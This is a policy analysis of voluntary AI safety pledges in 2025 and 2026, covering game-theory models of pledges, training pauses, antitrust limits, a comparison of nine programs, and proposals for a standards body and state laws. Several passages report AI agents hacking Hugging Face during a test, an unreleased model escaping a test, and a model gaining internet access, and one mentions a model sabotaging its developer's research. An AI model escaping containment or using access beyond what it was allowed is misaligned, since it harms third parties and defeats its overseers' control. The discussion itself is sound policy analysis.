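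A company can also influence its rivals by setting a good example, which the clauses don't fully account for. In September 2026, Anthropic committed to giving outside evaluators "employee-like access" to its offices and computers without waiting for anyone else. OpenAI's Sam Altman called this a "great idea" and said his company would follow, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). Giving evaluators access doesn't necessarily delay a release, however, so the example shows only that competitors will copy a fairly easy precaution. They may be slower to copy a harder one.

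### How long safeguards against misuse last

The conditional argument is strongest for misuse of models that anyone can download. Suppose a developer builds a model that could help an amateur make a biological weapon, and trains it to refuse. If another company releases an equally capable model *L* months later without effective safeguards, anyone the first model refused can use the second, so the first developer's safeguards delay misuse by about *L* months.

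The research group Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by seven months on average since 2023, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months. Most of the leading Chinese models can be downloaded, so seven months is a reasonable value for *L*.

The value of seven months depends on how long others need to build defenses. If software companies need ten months to find and fix the flaws that a new model could exploit, seven months of safeguards cover 70 percent of the dangerous period. If a new biological threat would take five years to defend against, the safeguards cover about 12 percent. A developer that withholds its model for a year protects nobody from this kind of misuse after the seventh month, unless the delay also slows the companies behind it.

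The estimate has several weaknesses. Epoch measured general ability, but a model can lag further behind in biology than in programming. The average also obscures the shortest lag, which matters most because the first unguarded model ends the protection even if most competitors take much longer. Followers can shorten the gap by training on a leader's answers, and anyone who steals the leader's model weights can eliminate it. But running a very large downloaded model takes expensive hardware and some skill, so a hosted model's safeguards still stop some people after *L* months.

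The calculation does not apply to accidents with a developer's own models. OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face during a test, before any release, and a careless competitor would not have made the hack less harmful. The same is true of a model that sabotages the company's research or helps build a more dangerous successor. These risks begin inside the company, and its precautions reduce the risks for as long as the precautions stay in place. OpenAI's clause is too broad because it covers every category of danger in the framework, including AI that improves itself.

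### A model of a race with optional pledges

A simple model shows how conditional promises might help. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) describes two developers racing for a large prize. In each round, a developer can take precautions, which cost money and slow it down, or skip them and risk a disaster that wipes out everything it has gained.

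In the main example, a careful developer takes 100 rounds to finish the race, a careless one moves 1.5 times as fast, and the prize is 10,000. If the chance of disaster is 50 percent, a developer's average payoff per round is as follows.

| | Rival is careful | Rival is careless |
|---|---|---|
| Developer is careful | 51 | 0.6 |
| Developer is careless | 76.2 | 38.5 |

The two developers would earn 51 each if both were careful, compared with 38.5 each if both were careless. But a developer earns more by being careless when its rival is careful, and earns almost nothing by being careful when its rival is careless. This conflict arises when the chance of disaster is between about 33 and 78 percent. Below that range, two careless developers earn more than two careful ones. Above it, developers tend to become careful without a pledge.

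The researchers then let developers pledge to be careful before the race, at a small cost. The pledge takes effect only if both agree. This produces five strategies:

- sign, keep the promise if the other developer signs too, and punish a partner that cheats
- sign and keep the promise on the same condition, but leave punishment to others
- sign and cheat
- refuse to sign and be careless
- refuse to sign but be careful anyway

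A signatory that cheats faces a sanction that slows it down, but a developer that refuses to sign does not. The sanction can come from an outside institution or from the other signatory, which slows itself down somewhat by imposing it.

The researchers simulated a population of 100 developers that tend to copy whichever strategies earn more. In the lower part of the range where interests conflict, signatories that punish cheats came to dominate. They succeeded because they drop their own precautions when the other side refuses to sign. A holdout earns 76.2 against a careful rival but only 38.5 against one of these signatories, while two signatories earn nearly 51 each. The threat to drop precautions makes signing worthwhile, so the model offers some support for rival-conduct clauses.

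This works well only if punishing a cheat doesn't slow the punisher much. In one version, a sanction cuts the cheat's speed from 1.5 to 0.5 and the punisher's from 1 to 0.7, so the punisher still wins. In another, the punisher loses as much speed as the cheat, which brings the punisher to a halt, and some cheating can survive.

Han and colleagues prefer pledges to a penalty on all careless developers because such a penalty also discourages risk-taking that they count as socially beneficial when the chance of disaster is low. But a disaster in the model harms only the developers that took the risk, so their measure of "social welfare" leaves out the public, whom many of the AI risks that worry governments would also harm. At a 20 percent chance of disaster, two careless developers together gain about 21 more per round than two careful ones. Their carelessness would still leave society worse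 off if a disaster also cost the public more than about 106 for each round of the race, slightly more than the 102 per round that two careful developers earn together.

The two-player setup also makes conditional promises look easier than they are. In the game, a signatory can be careless toward a holdout and careful toward everyone else, but a real developer trains one model for the whole market. If it drops a precaution because of one holdout, it drops that precaution for everyone. Han and colleagues say that a version with more players gives the same qualitative results, but they did not test pledges among several developers in this paper. Real companies have no lawful way to slow a competitor down, so governments would have to impose the sanctions.

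### Pauses that nobody matched

In February 2026, the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind suggested that no single AI company could slow down without help from regulators, according to Semafor. In August, OpenAI slowed down without that help. After an unreleased model escaped from a test, the company paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns by trial and error (eWeek, *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*, 2026). It also moved resources to safety work, according to Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026).

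That pause lasted two weeks. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes a second pause, from September 20 to October 1, when the company stopped training and testing its most capable models because one had gained limited access to the internet. No other developer publicly matched either pause, though the second was hard to match because OpenAI disclosed it only after training had resumed.

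The pauses only slightly weaken the claim that competition keeps a company from stopping alone. Together they took about 25 days, or an eighth of a seven-month lead over downloadable models, and the first stopped only part of the company's training. OpenAI's lead over Anthropic or Google is much shorter, if it has one. OpenAI also had its own reasons to stop, because another escape could have brought lawsuits and government action. A company will pause more readily to fix a danger to itself than to protect the public from a danger that its competitors also create.

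At a staff meeting in September, Altman discussed coordinating a voluntary pause with rival developers, according to Siddiqui (2026). This was a change from OpenAI's position in June. The same week that Anthropic said it would be good for the world to have the option of a pause, OpenAI argued that democratic governments, rather than private companies acting alone, should set the rules (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

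### The proposals to slow everyone down

On September 12, Amodei published an essay calling for the whole industry to slow down. Altman, Elon Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis agreed within hours. Musk suggested that the leading American developers and three or four Chinese ones test each other's models before release, as Rubio-Licht (2026) reported in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*. OpenAI backed a bipartisan House bill that would require frontier developers to admit outside evaluators. None of the four executives announced a date for their company to slow down.

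Amodei's second essay, on November 30, outlined legislation based on the idea. Developers would have to assess the risks of models they use only internally, as well as those they sell. Government agencies or licensed testers would examine frontier models and could block a training run, and outside evaluators would work inside each company. A "speed limit" would require developers to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. An agency would hold back any model whose safeguards were inadequate for its abilities. Amodei still opposes a general pause, which he considers infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

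Anthropic immediately adopted a shorter version of the speed limit. It will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve future ones, and the wait could grow, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). The wait it accepts alone is between a sixth and a quarter of the one it would accept if the law bound everyone. The two waits may not cover exactly the same models, but the gap roughly measures how much competition weakens a voluntary precaution.

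OpenAI published its own proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, the same day. It calls for limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people. Michael Parekh points out in his newsletter *AI: Reset to Zero* (2026) that the proposal names no government role, waiting period or means of enforcement. Without these, each developer would still have to trust the others to observe the limits.

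Critics suspect the leading companies want rules that protect their position. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). Trent (2026) wrote in *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee* that talk of slowing the frontier "functions like a moat." Anthropic's motives were already in question in June, when Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) noted that the company had reportedly filed for a stock market listing days before raising the idea of a pause.

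The charge fits some parts of the plan better than others. A company with billions in revenue can afford permanent evaluators and licensed tests more easily than a startup can, and Amodei's support for tighter controls on exports to China would hold back competitors. But a waiting period sets back the leader most, because followers can use the time to catch up. Amodei also wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws, and says that obeying the new rules should not protect companies from lawsuits. A company seeking protection from competition and liability would probably ask for the opposite.

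In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepts that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but objects to letting the industry police itself. He argues in his newsletter that bank examiners, whom Amodei uses as the example for embedded evaluators, work only because the government can impose serious penalties. That is a good argument against relying on evaluators invited by a company, but a weaker one against the November plan, which would let the government stop a training run.

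### Whether competitors may agree to slow down

Altman said in September that OpenAI did not need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before addressing safety. He was right about OpenAI's own conduct. The Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and a company that pauses alone has not made an agreement. A promise among five developers to release no new models for six months would be much riskier legally, because it resembles a cartel's agreement to cut output, which courts usually condemn without considering its benefits.

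A concern for safety might not make such an agreement legal. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids led to unsafe work. The Supreme Court rejected the defense because Congress had already decided in favor of competition, so the association could not argue that competition itself was harmful. In 1969, the Justice Department also sued the large American carmakers for conspiring to delay pollution-control technology, and the companies settled. An AI slowdown would be meant to protect the public, but after the engineers' case, developers could not count on a court to weigh that in their favor.

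Developers can cooperate in other ways with less antitrust risk. Agreements on how to test models or to warn each other about dangerous behavior do not directly limit what anyone sells, so courts are more likely to weigh their benefits. Competitors may also lobby together for a law that slows them all, and obeying such a law is not collusion. The Defense Production Act also lets the government sponsor voluntary agreements for national defense and gives participants a defense against antitrust claims.

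The antitrust risk of a rival-conduct clause depends partly on how companies adopt it. A developer can announce by itself that it will delay a model if its competitors do the same, and courts do not treat similar behavior alone as proof of an agreement. But if executives negotiated matching clauses in private, a prosecutor could present the clauses as evidence of an agreement. Company lawyers are therefore most likely to oppose the most useful kind of conditional promise, in which each company states exactly what it will do and what it requires in return.

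## Which conditions gave programs coverage and effect

Competitors cannot lawfully force one another to be careful, so a voluntary program depends heavily on its design and its backers. The table compares nine programs, five from other industries and four from AI, each at or near its largest size.

| Program | Coverage | Outside checking | Penalty for breach | Member-only benefit | Threat of law | Best evidence of additional effect |
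|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible Care (1989) | Most US chemical output | None until certification in 2005 | Expulsion, rarely a real threat | Lobbying and other services | Yes, after Bhopal | Fewer accidents, but no less pollution |
| 33/50 (1991) | 13% of eligible companies, 62% of releases | None | None | Advice and publicity | Congress had listed the chemicals for regulation | Studies disagree |
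| INPO (1979) | Every US nuclear utility | Inspection by peers | Bad ratings, seen by rivals and the insurer | Access to insurance | Strong: the regulator can close plants | Detailed histories, no comparison group |
| Gene synthesis consortium (2009) | About 80% of capacity, one company in nine | Entry test only | None known | Good reputation | Weak in 2009, stronger by 2026 | None: members could already screen |
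| Net-Zero Banking Alliance (2021) | 41% of world banking assets | None | None known | Better climate ratings | Weak | Published targets, but no cut in lending |
| White House pledge (2023) | 16 companies, including most US leaders | None | None | Publicity | Some: the text anticipated regulation | Disclosure scores for signatories only |
| Seoul commitments (2024) | 20 companies, few of them Chinese | None | None | Publicity | Some: the EU was adopting its AI Act | Up to eight new safety frameworks |
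| EU code (2025) | Most Western leaders, not Meta | EU AI Office | Fines under the AI Act | Simpler supervision | The Act already binds everyone | No published measurements |
| White House accord (2026) | Six US companies | Auditor that each company hires | None | None evident | Weak from Trump, stronger from Congress | Too early |

The coverage figures measure different things, so 80 percent of DNA-making capacity is not comparable with 41 percent of bank assets. Wide coverage was still fairly common, but there was rarely good evidence of an effect. The clearest changes in conduct were the fall in accidents at Responsible Care plants, if the estimates are right, and the surge in new safety frameworks around the 2025 Paris summit.

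### Who signed which AI pledge

Anthropic and OpenAI are the only companies that signed all five of the main Western texts. Every other large developer signed only some of them.

| Company | White House 2023 | Seoul 2024 | China 2024 | EU code 2025 | Accord 2026 | Paris Call 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
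| Google | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Microsoft | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Amazon | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |
| Meta | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes | No |
| Nvidia | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes | No |
| xAI | No | Yes | No | Safety chapter | Yes | No |
| Cohere | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Mistral | No | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Zhipu | No | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
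| Alibaba | No | No | Yes | No | No | No |
| DeepSeek | No | No | Yes | No | No | No |

A "no" does not always mean that a company refused, because the White House chose which companies to approach in 2023 and American companies had little reason to join a Chinese pledge. The mixed records also make it hard to sort companies into careful signatories and careless holdouts. Meta refused the EU code, but its chief executive drafted the 2026 accord. Microsoft signed the Paris Call but not the accord, and Google did the opposite.

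Fear of enforcement explains only some of the gaps in membership. Among the eight large American developers in the table, Meta and Nvidia stayed out of the EU code and xAI signed only part of it. Five of the eight did not sign the Paris Call, which nobody enforces. The US government did not sign it either, and some companies may have followed its lead. A pledge's sponsor may therefore affect who joins as much as its terms do.

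### Checking, expulsion, benefits and legal duties

The nuclear industry's INPO is the best argument for independent checking. Responsible Care is the best counterexample, because outside certification had no measurable effect on its members' accidents. One difference is that INPO took its inspection findings to people with power over a plant's managers, while Responsible Care's certifiers mainly confirmed that a company followed the required procedures. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a US nonprofit, told Rubio-Licht that outside AI testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools," including a duty to fix what the testers find.

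The 2026 accord partly addresses that objection. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that an internal team and a board committee must both ensure that the company fixes the problems its auditors find. But the team works for the company, the committee members serve on its board, and the auditors depend on its fees.

Some promises don't need inspection because anyone can see whether a company has kept them. For example, several Seoul signatories published their first safety frameworks on time, although nobody was checking on them. Inspection matters more for promises to run tests or protect model weights, which a company can break without outsiders noticing.

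Some evidence also supports expulsion. Among the trade-association programs that Lenox and Nash compared, those with a history of expelling members avoided attracting the worst polluters. INPO is a counterexample. When Peach Bottom's owner resisted its advice, INPO's president went to the company's board instead of expelling the company. Expulsion would have ended inspections at a plant that badly needed them.

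An expelled company loses only what membership was worth to it. In the ten-lab game, a signatory gains 2.5 by secretly skipping the precaution. A member-only benefit worth 2.5 is enough to deter this if inspectors catch every cheat, but the benefit has to be worth 10 if they catch only one in four. The threat of expulsion would not have deterred the American banks, which wanted to leave their alliance anyway.

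Benefits reserved for members attract signatures. Nuclear utilities needed insurance, and chemical companies wanted their association's lobbying. But joining Responsible Care did not reduce companies' pollution, and banks' climate ratings rose after they joined the net-zero alliance even though their lending barely changed. A benefit changes conduct only if a company can lose it by behaving badly. The first US funding rule for synthetic DNA did not meet this condition because suppliers could qualify by vouching for themselves.

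When the law imposes a duty on every company, a holdout saves less by staying out of a voluntary program. Large chemical plants had to report their toxic emissions whether or not their owners joined the Responsible Care pledge, and non-members improved faster than members. The reporting law may have had more effect than the pledge, but researchers can't test this against similar plants that were exempt from reporting because they have none.

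A legal duty may achieve little more than a promise if nobody can enforce it. Before the European Commission could impose fines, one of its officials said that larger developers were hesitating to share even the training-data summary that the EU's AI Act required.

### Strict terms and wide membership

Stricter terms change more of what members do, but they usually discourage companies from joining. Suppose ten developers each account for a tenth of the total risk, and their government can offer one of three pledges.

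| Terms | Developers that sign | Cut in each signatory's risk | Cut in total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 3 | 50% | 15% |
| Moderate | 8 | 20% | 16% |
| Loose | 10 | 2% | 2% |

The loose pledge has perfect coverage but achieves the least, and it achieves nothing if signatories already took the precaution it requires. The strict and moderate pledges have nearly equal effects, so the choice between them depends on who signs. If the three strict signatories accounted for half of all the risk, the strict pledge would cut total risk by 25 percent and the moderate one by about 17 percent.

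The value of wide coverage also depends on the danger. Three strict signatories can prevent accidents in their own labs whatever the other seven do. But someone who wants to use a model to make a weapon needs only one unguarded model, and even the moderate pledge leaves two. Wide coverage therefore matters more for preventing misuse, provided the terms are strict enough to stop it.

Looser terms have not reliably attracted more companies. The Seoul signatories promised to withhold a model whose risks they could not control. The Paris Call and the 2026 accord contain no such promise, yet both have fewer corporate signatories. The net-zero alliance weakened its rules in 2025 and kept losing banks. When companies stay out for political reasons, weakening the text reduces its effect without increasing coverage.

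Another approach is to start with easy terms and tighten them later. Amodei called the accord only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*), and the signatories agreed to meet regularly to set standards. But a company that signed because the terms were easy has a reason to resist harder ones. The net-zero alliance's members voted to tighten their rules in 2024, and the biggest American banks had left within a year.

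A valuable enough benefit can ease the trade-off between strict terms and wide membership. In the example, if the five developers that would otherwise accept only moderate terms accepted the strict ones to get government contracts, eight developers would each halve their risk and total risk would fall by 40 percent. INPO achieved both strict inspection and full membership because a utility could hardly operate without insurance.

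### How little nine cases can prove

INPO had intrusive inspectors, a benefit its members needed and a powerful regulator in the background, so nobody can tell from its record which of the three mattered most. Its industry was also small and had no foreign competition, which may have mattered more than any of them. Each of these four conditions can be present or absent, which gives 16 possible combinations, too many for nine programs to cover.

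Coincidence is a serious risk with so few cases. Suppose two of nine programs succeed purely by luck, and a given condition is present in three of the nine. The chance that both successes have it is 1 in 12. With four such conditions, independent of one another, the chance that both successes share at least one is about 29 percent. A researcher could easily mistake that shared condition for a cause of success.

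The nine cases are also well known and left good records, so they are not a random sample. A pledge that failed unnoticed might have left no records. The AI cases are not independent, because many of the same companies signed them and the Seoul text repeats the White House commitments. The comparison is more useful for disproving simple rules, such as the idea that certification is enough, than for establishing new ones.

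### Government purchasing

A government can require precautions from the companies that sell it AI, whether or not they have signed a voluntary commitment. Microsoft and Amazon are both major suppliers to US agencies. If the agencies bought only from companies with an external safety auditor, the two companies would have a strong reason to hire one despite staying out of the accord.

Such conditions are easy to create. In July 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that met his standards for truthfulness and political neutrality. But a president can use such conditions for purposes other than safety, as Trump did, and the next president can change them.

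Purchasing rules do not directly affect a developer that sells mainly to consumers or abroad. DeepSeek, for example, can give its models away without a US government contract. But a rule could cover what contractors use as well as what they sell. A 2018 law bars agencies from doing business with companies that use certain equipment from the Chinese manufacturer Huawei. A similar rule for AI could keep untested foreign models out of many American businesses, though criminals could still download them.

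### Insurance

Insurers could refuse to cover a developer that skips safety tests, or charge it more. This threat is stronger when lawsuits are likely. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that OpenAI faces a class action over the Hugging Face hack and that Anthropic's stock market prospectus warned of "significant and unpredictable legal claims." A developer may need insurance to keep worried investors and business customers.

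Insurance would work best on medium-sized companies. Google and Meta are rich enough to pay for all but the largest losses themselves. A small developer may not care about a huge loss, because it cannot lose more than it has. Suppose a company with $100 million in assets faces a 1 percent chance of causing $10 billion in damage. The expected damage is $100 million, but the company's own expected loss is only $1 million, so it has little reason to buy adequate cover or pay for expensive precautions. Compulsory insurance, which Trout proposes, would correct this if the required cover were large enough.

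A foreign developer with no assets in the country has even less to fear from a lawsuit, but insurers can still influence the businesses that use its models. A hospital's insurer, for example, could exclude claims caused by a downloaded model that no independent body has tested. That would discourage careless use by legitimate organizations, but it would not deter attackers, who do not need insurance.

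### Access to computing power

Training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of specialized chips. Most developers buy them from Nvidia or rent them from cloud companies such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft. A government could require these suppliers to serve only developers that meet a safety standard. This would cover startups that sign no pledges and foreign developers that depend on American chips or data centers.

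The suppliers are badly placed to do it by themselves. If the cloud companies jointly refused to serve a careless developer, they would risk an antitrust case for boycotting a competitor. All three also have a stake in the outcome because they build their own models and have invested in other developers.

A developer with its own chips is harder to reach. Google designs its own, and Chinese companies can buy from domestic makers. US export controls already restrict sales of the most advanced chips to China, but *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) reported that Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, almost matched the best American models in July. Some observers suspected that Moonshot had obtained restricted chips or trained its model on the answers of American ones. Chip controls alone would not have prevented Moonshot from training on those answers.

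Export bans can also stop working as a threat once they are imposed. A Chinese developer gains nothing by adopting American safety standards if it cannot buy advanced American chips either way. To influence its conduct, the United States would have to offer chips in return for precautions it could verify, which would be politically difficult and might strengthen a rival's military.

Restricting access to computing power does little to control models that people have already downloaded. Running a copy takes a small fraction of the hardware needed to train the model, and suppliers can't tell from an order for a few servers what the buyer intends to run on them.

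### The proposed standards body

On July 14, 2026, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed an American body to test frontier models in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. He suggested modeling it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which US brokerage firms fund and a federal agency oversees. At first, developers would voluntarily submit their models up to 30 days before release. The body would test them for skill at hacking, biological weapons and deception. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before its developer could offer it in the United States.

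The compulsory stage would reach many holdouts. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) reports that it would apply to frontier models from any country, whether or not people can download them. Alibaba or Moonshot could not sell access to a model in the United States without submitting it.

Kahn cites a Bloomberg report that the White House later considered a version of the plan overseen by the Securities and Exchange Commission. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that a draft executive order failed to win enough support within the administration. By September, the three companies were planning to launch a body without government oversight by early 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*.

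The companies' version of a standards body could still be useful. 金融界's *谷歌、OpenAI与Anthropic据称推进组建AI安全标准机构，暂定名前沿AI标准局* (2026) reports that the body would turn developers' earlier promises into specific standards and decide who is qualified to audit them. Under the White House accord, each company sets its own standards and picks its own auditor. But no one has announced what the body could do to a member that fails to meet its standards, and it would have no power over a developer that doesn't join.

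FINRA has power because the law requires nearly every US brokerage that deals with the public to belong to it, so expulsion puts a firm out of business. AI companies cannot create such a legal requirement themselves, and a developer expelled from a voluntary AI body might lose some prestige. Hassabis told Axios that being tested would itself be prestigious. That may attract developers that want to be counted among the leaders, but it gives a developer that is already a leader little reason to stay.

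Brokerages are legally required to belong to FINRA, but critics still fault its enforcement. Kahn cites a consulting firm's finding that in FINRA's first year with the power to label high-risk brokerages "restricted," it labeled none, although at least 13 seemed to deserve it. A former FINRA head of enforcement said its fines are so low that some large firms find it cheaper to pay them than to comply.

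In *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy compare industry funding to that of the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, which collected fees from the companies they rated. They want money from outside the industry to pay for writing standards, but would let AI companies fund shared testing equipment. They also want each company's funding tied to access to its models, so that the company cannot quietly withdraw either one. At present, testers see only what a company chooses to show them, one release at a time.

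Tests before release would also miss some dangers. OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face during an internal test, when the 30-day review might not have begun. Nguyen and colleagues would therefore include models used only inside a company. Kahn points out that a government could build a dangerous model for its own military and never seek American customers.

Downloadable models are the largest gap in coverage. The United States could forbid American websites from hosting an untested model, but copies would remain on foreign sites and private computers. Hassabis warned in July that dangerous biological and nuclear capabilities could appear in open models within 18 months. If he is right, a testing body that opens in early 2027 will have about a year to become compulsory before some of the models it most needs to test can no longer be withdrawn.

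### State laws in California, New York and Illinois

Three states have passed laws that impose duties on large frontier developers whether or not they have signed a pledge. Only California's SB 53 has taken effect so far, in January 2026. It requires developers to publish safety frameworks, report serious incidents within 15 days, and protect employees who expose dangers. Whistleblowers can partly substitute for inspectors because they can see whether their employer runs the tests it promised.

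New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and allows 72 hours to report an incident, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). Illinois's law is the first state law to require annual independent audits, which will start in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). Microsoft and Amazon, which did not sign the accord, will then have a legal duty similar to its main promise.

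The laws apply according to a developer's size as well as its models' capability. New York's safety duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and California uses the same figure for its heaviest duties. Alibaba earns far more than that, so being Chinese would not exempt it. A startup with $200 million in revenue escapes those duties even if its model is just as dangerous. A state would also struggle to obtain documents or collect a fine from a foreign company with no office or assets in the country, and it cannot recall a model that people have already downloaded.

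State penalties are small for the companies the laws reach. New York's maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, or 0.002 percent of the revenue of a company that earns $50 billion a year. The EU's maximum fine of 3 percent of revenue would be $1.5 billion for the same company. State laws probably work more through publicity and the lawsuits that a published failure can attract than through fines. They are also at risk, because some members of Congress have tried to override state AI rules.

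### Do these tools protect large firms or weaken the law?

Audits, insurance and licensed tests cost a small company a larger share of its revenue than a large one. A $5 million audit is 0.01 percent of revenue for a developer that earns $50 billion and 10 percent for one that earns $50 million. If the largest developers also run the standards body, they can choose tests that suit their own methods. Members could then use safety rules to keep competitors out, as a cartel would.

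Exempting small companies lowers the barrier for them, but some small companies build dangerous models. It is better to base the duties on what a model can do and have the largest developers pay for the tests. Hassabis proposes benchmarks to decide which models count as frontier. Nguyen and colleagues want shared testing equipment, which would spare each startup from building its own. Neither proposal settles who writes the standards, so independent control of that step matters more than who pays for the tests.

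Developers of open models have a stronger complaint. A rule that a developer must be able to shut down every copy of its model would in effect ban downloadable releases, while foreign ones remained available. The Paris Call tries to avoid such a ban by having developers promise shutdown mechanisms only for operations "within their control," according to the text published by Government.nl. Developers also acknowledge the danger of people removing a model's safeguards, but want to preserve the benefits of open releases for research. The wording spares open developers a duty they could not meet, but leaves others to deal with the danger of removed safeguards.

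The other objection is that a weak program can take the place of a strong law. Basu reports that after the accord, the Trump adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Duball describes the accord as a stopgap for federal legislation, which Trump still opposes. Climate Challenge is a precedent, since its sponsors said that an effective voluntary effort might make legislation unnecessary. Congress did not cap power plants' carbon emissions in the following years, though it might not have done so without the program either.

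Voluntary programs can also make later legislation easier. Developers were publishing safety frameworks before California required them, so legislators had working examples. The accord's signatories may find it harder to call audits impractical once they have paid for some. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio accepts the practical case for starting with a voluntary body but, according to Kahn, insists on a clear plan for making it mandatory. Under Hassabis's proposal, compulsion "could quickly follow" once the tests work, but the proposal doesn't set a date or specify who would decide that they work. Amodei would skip the voluntary stage. He wants a federal agency with the power to block releases from its first day, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), but Congress would have to create it.
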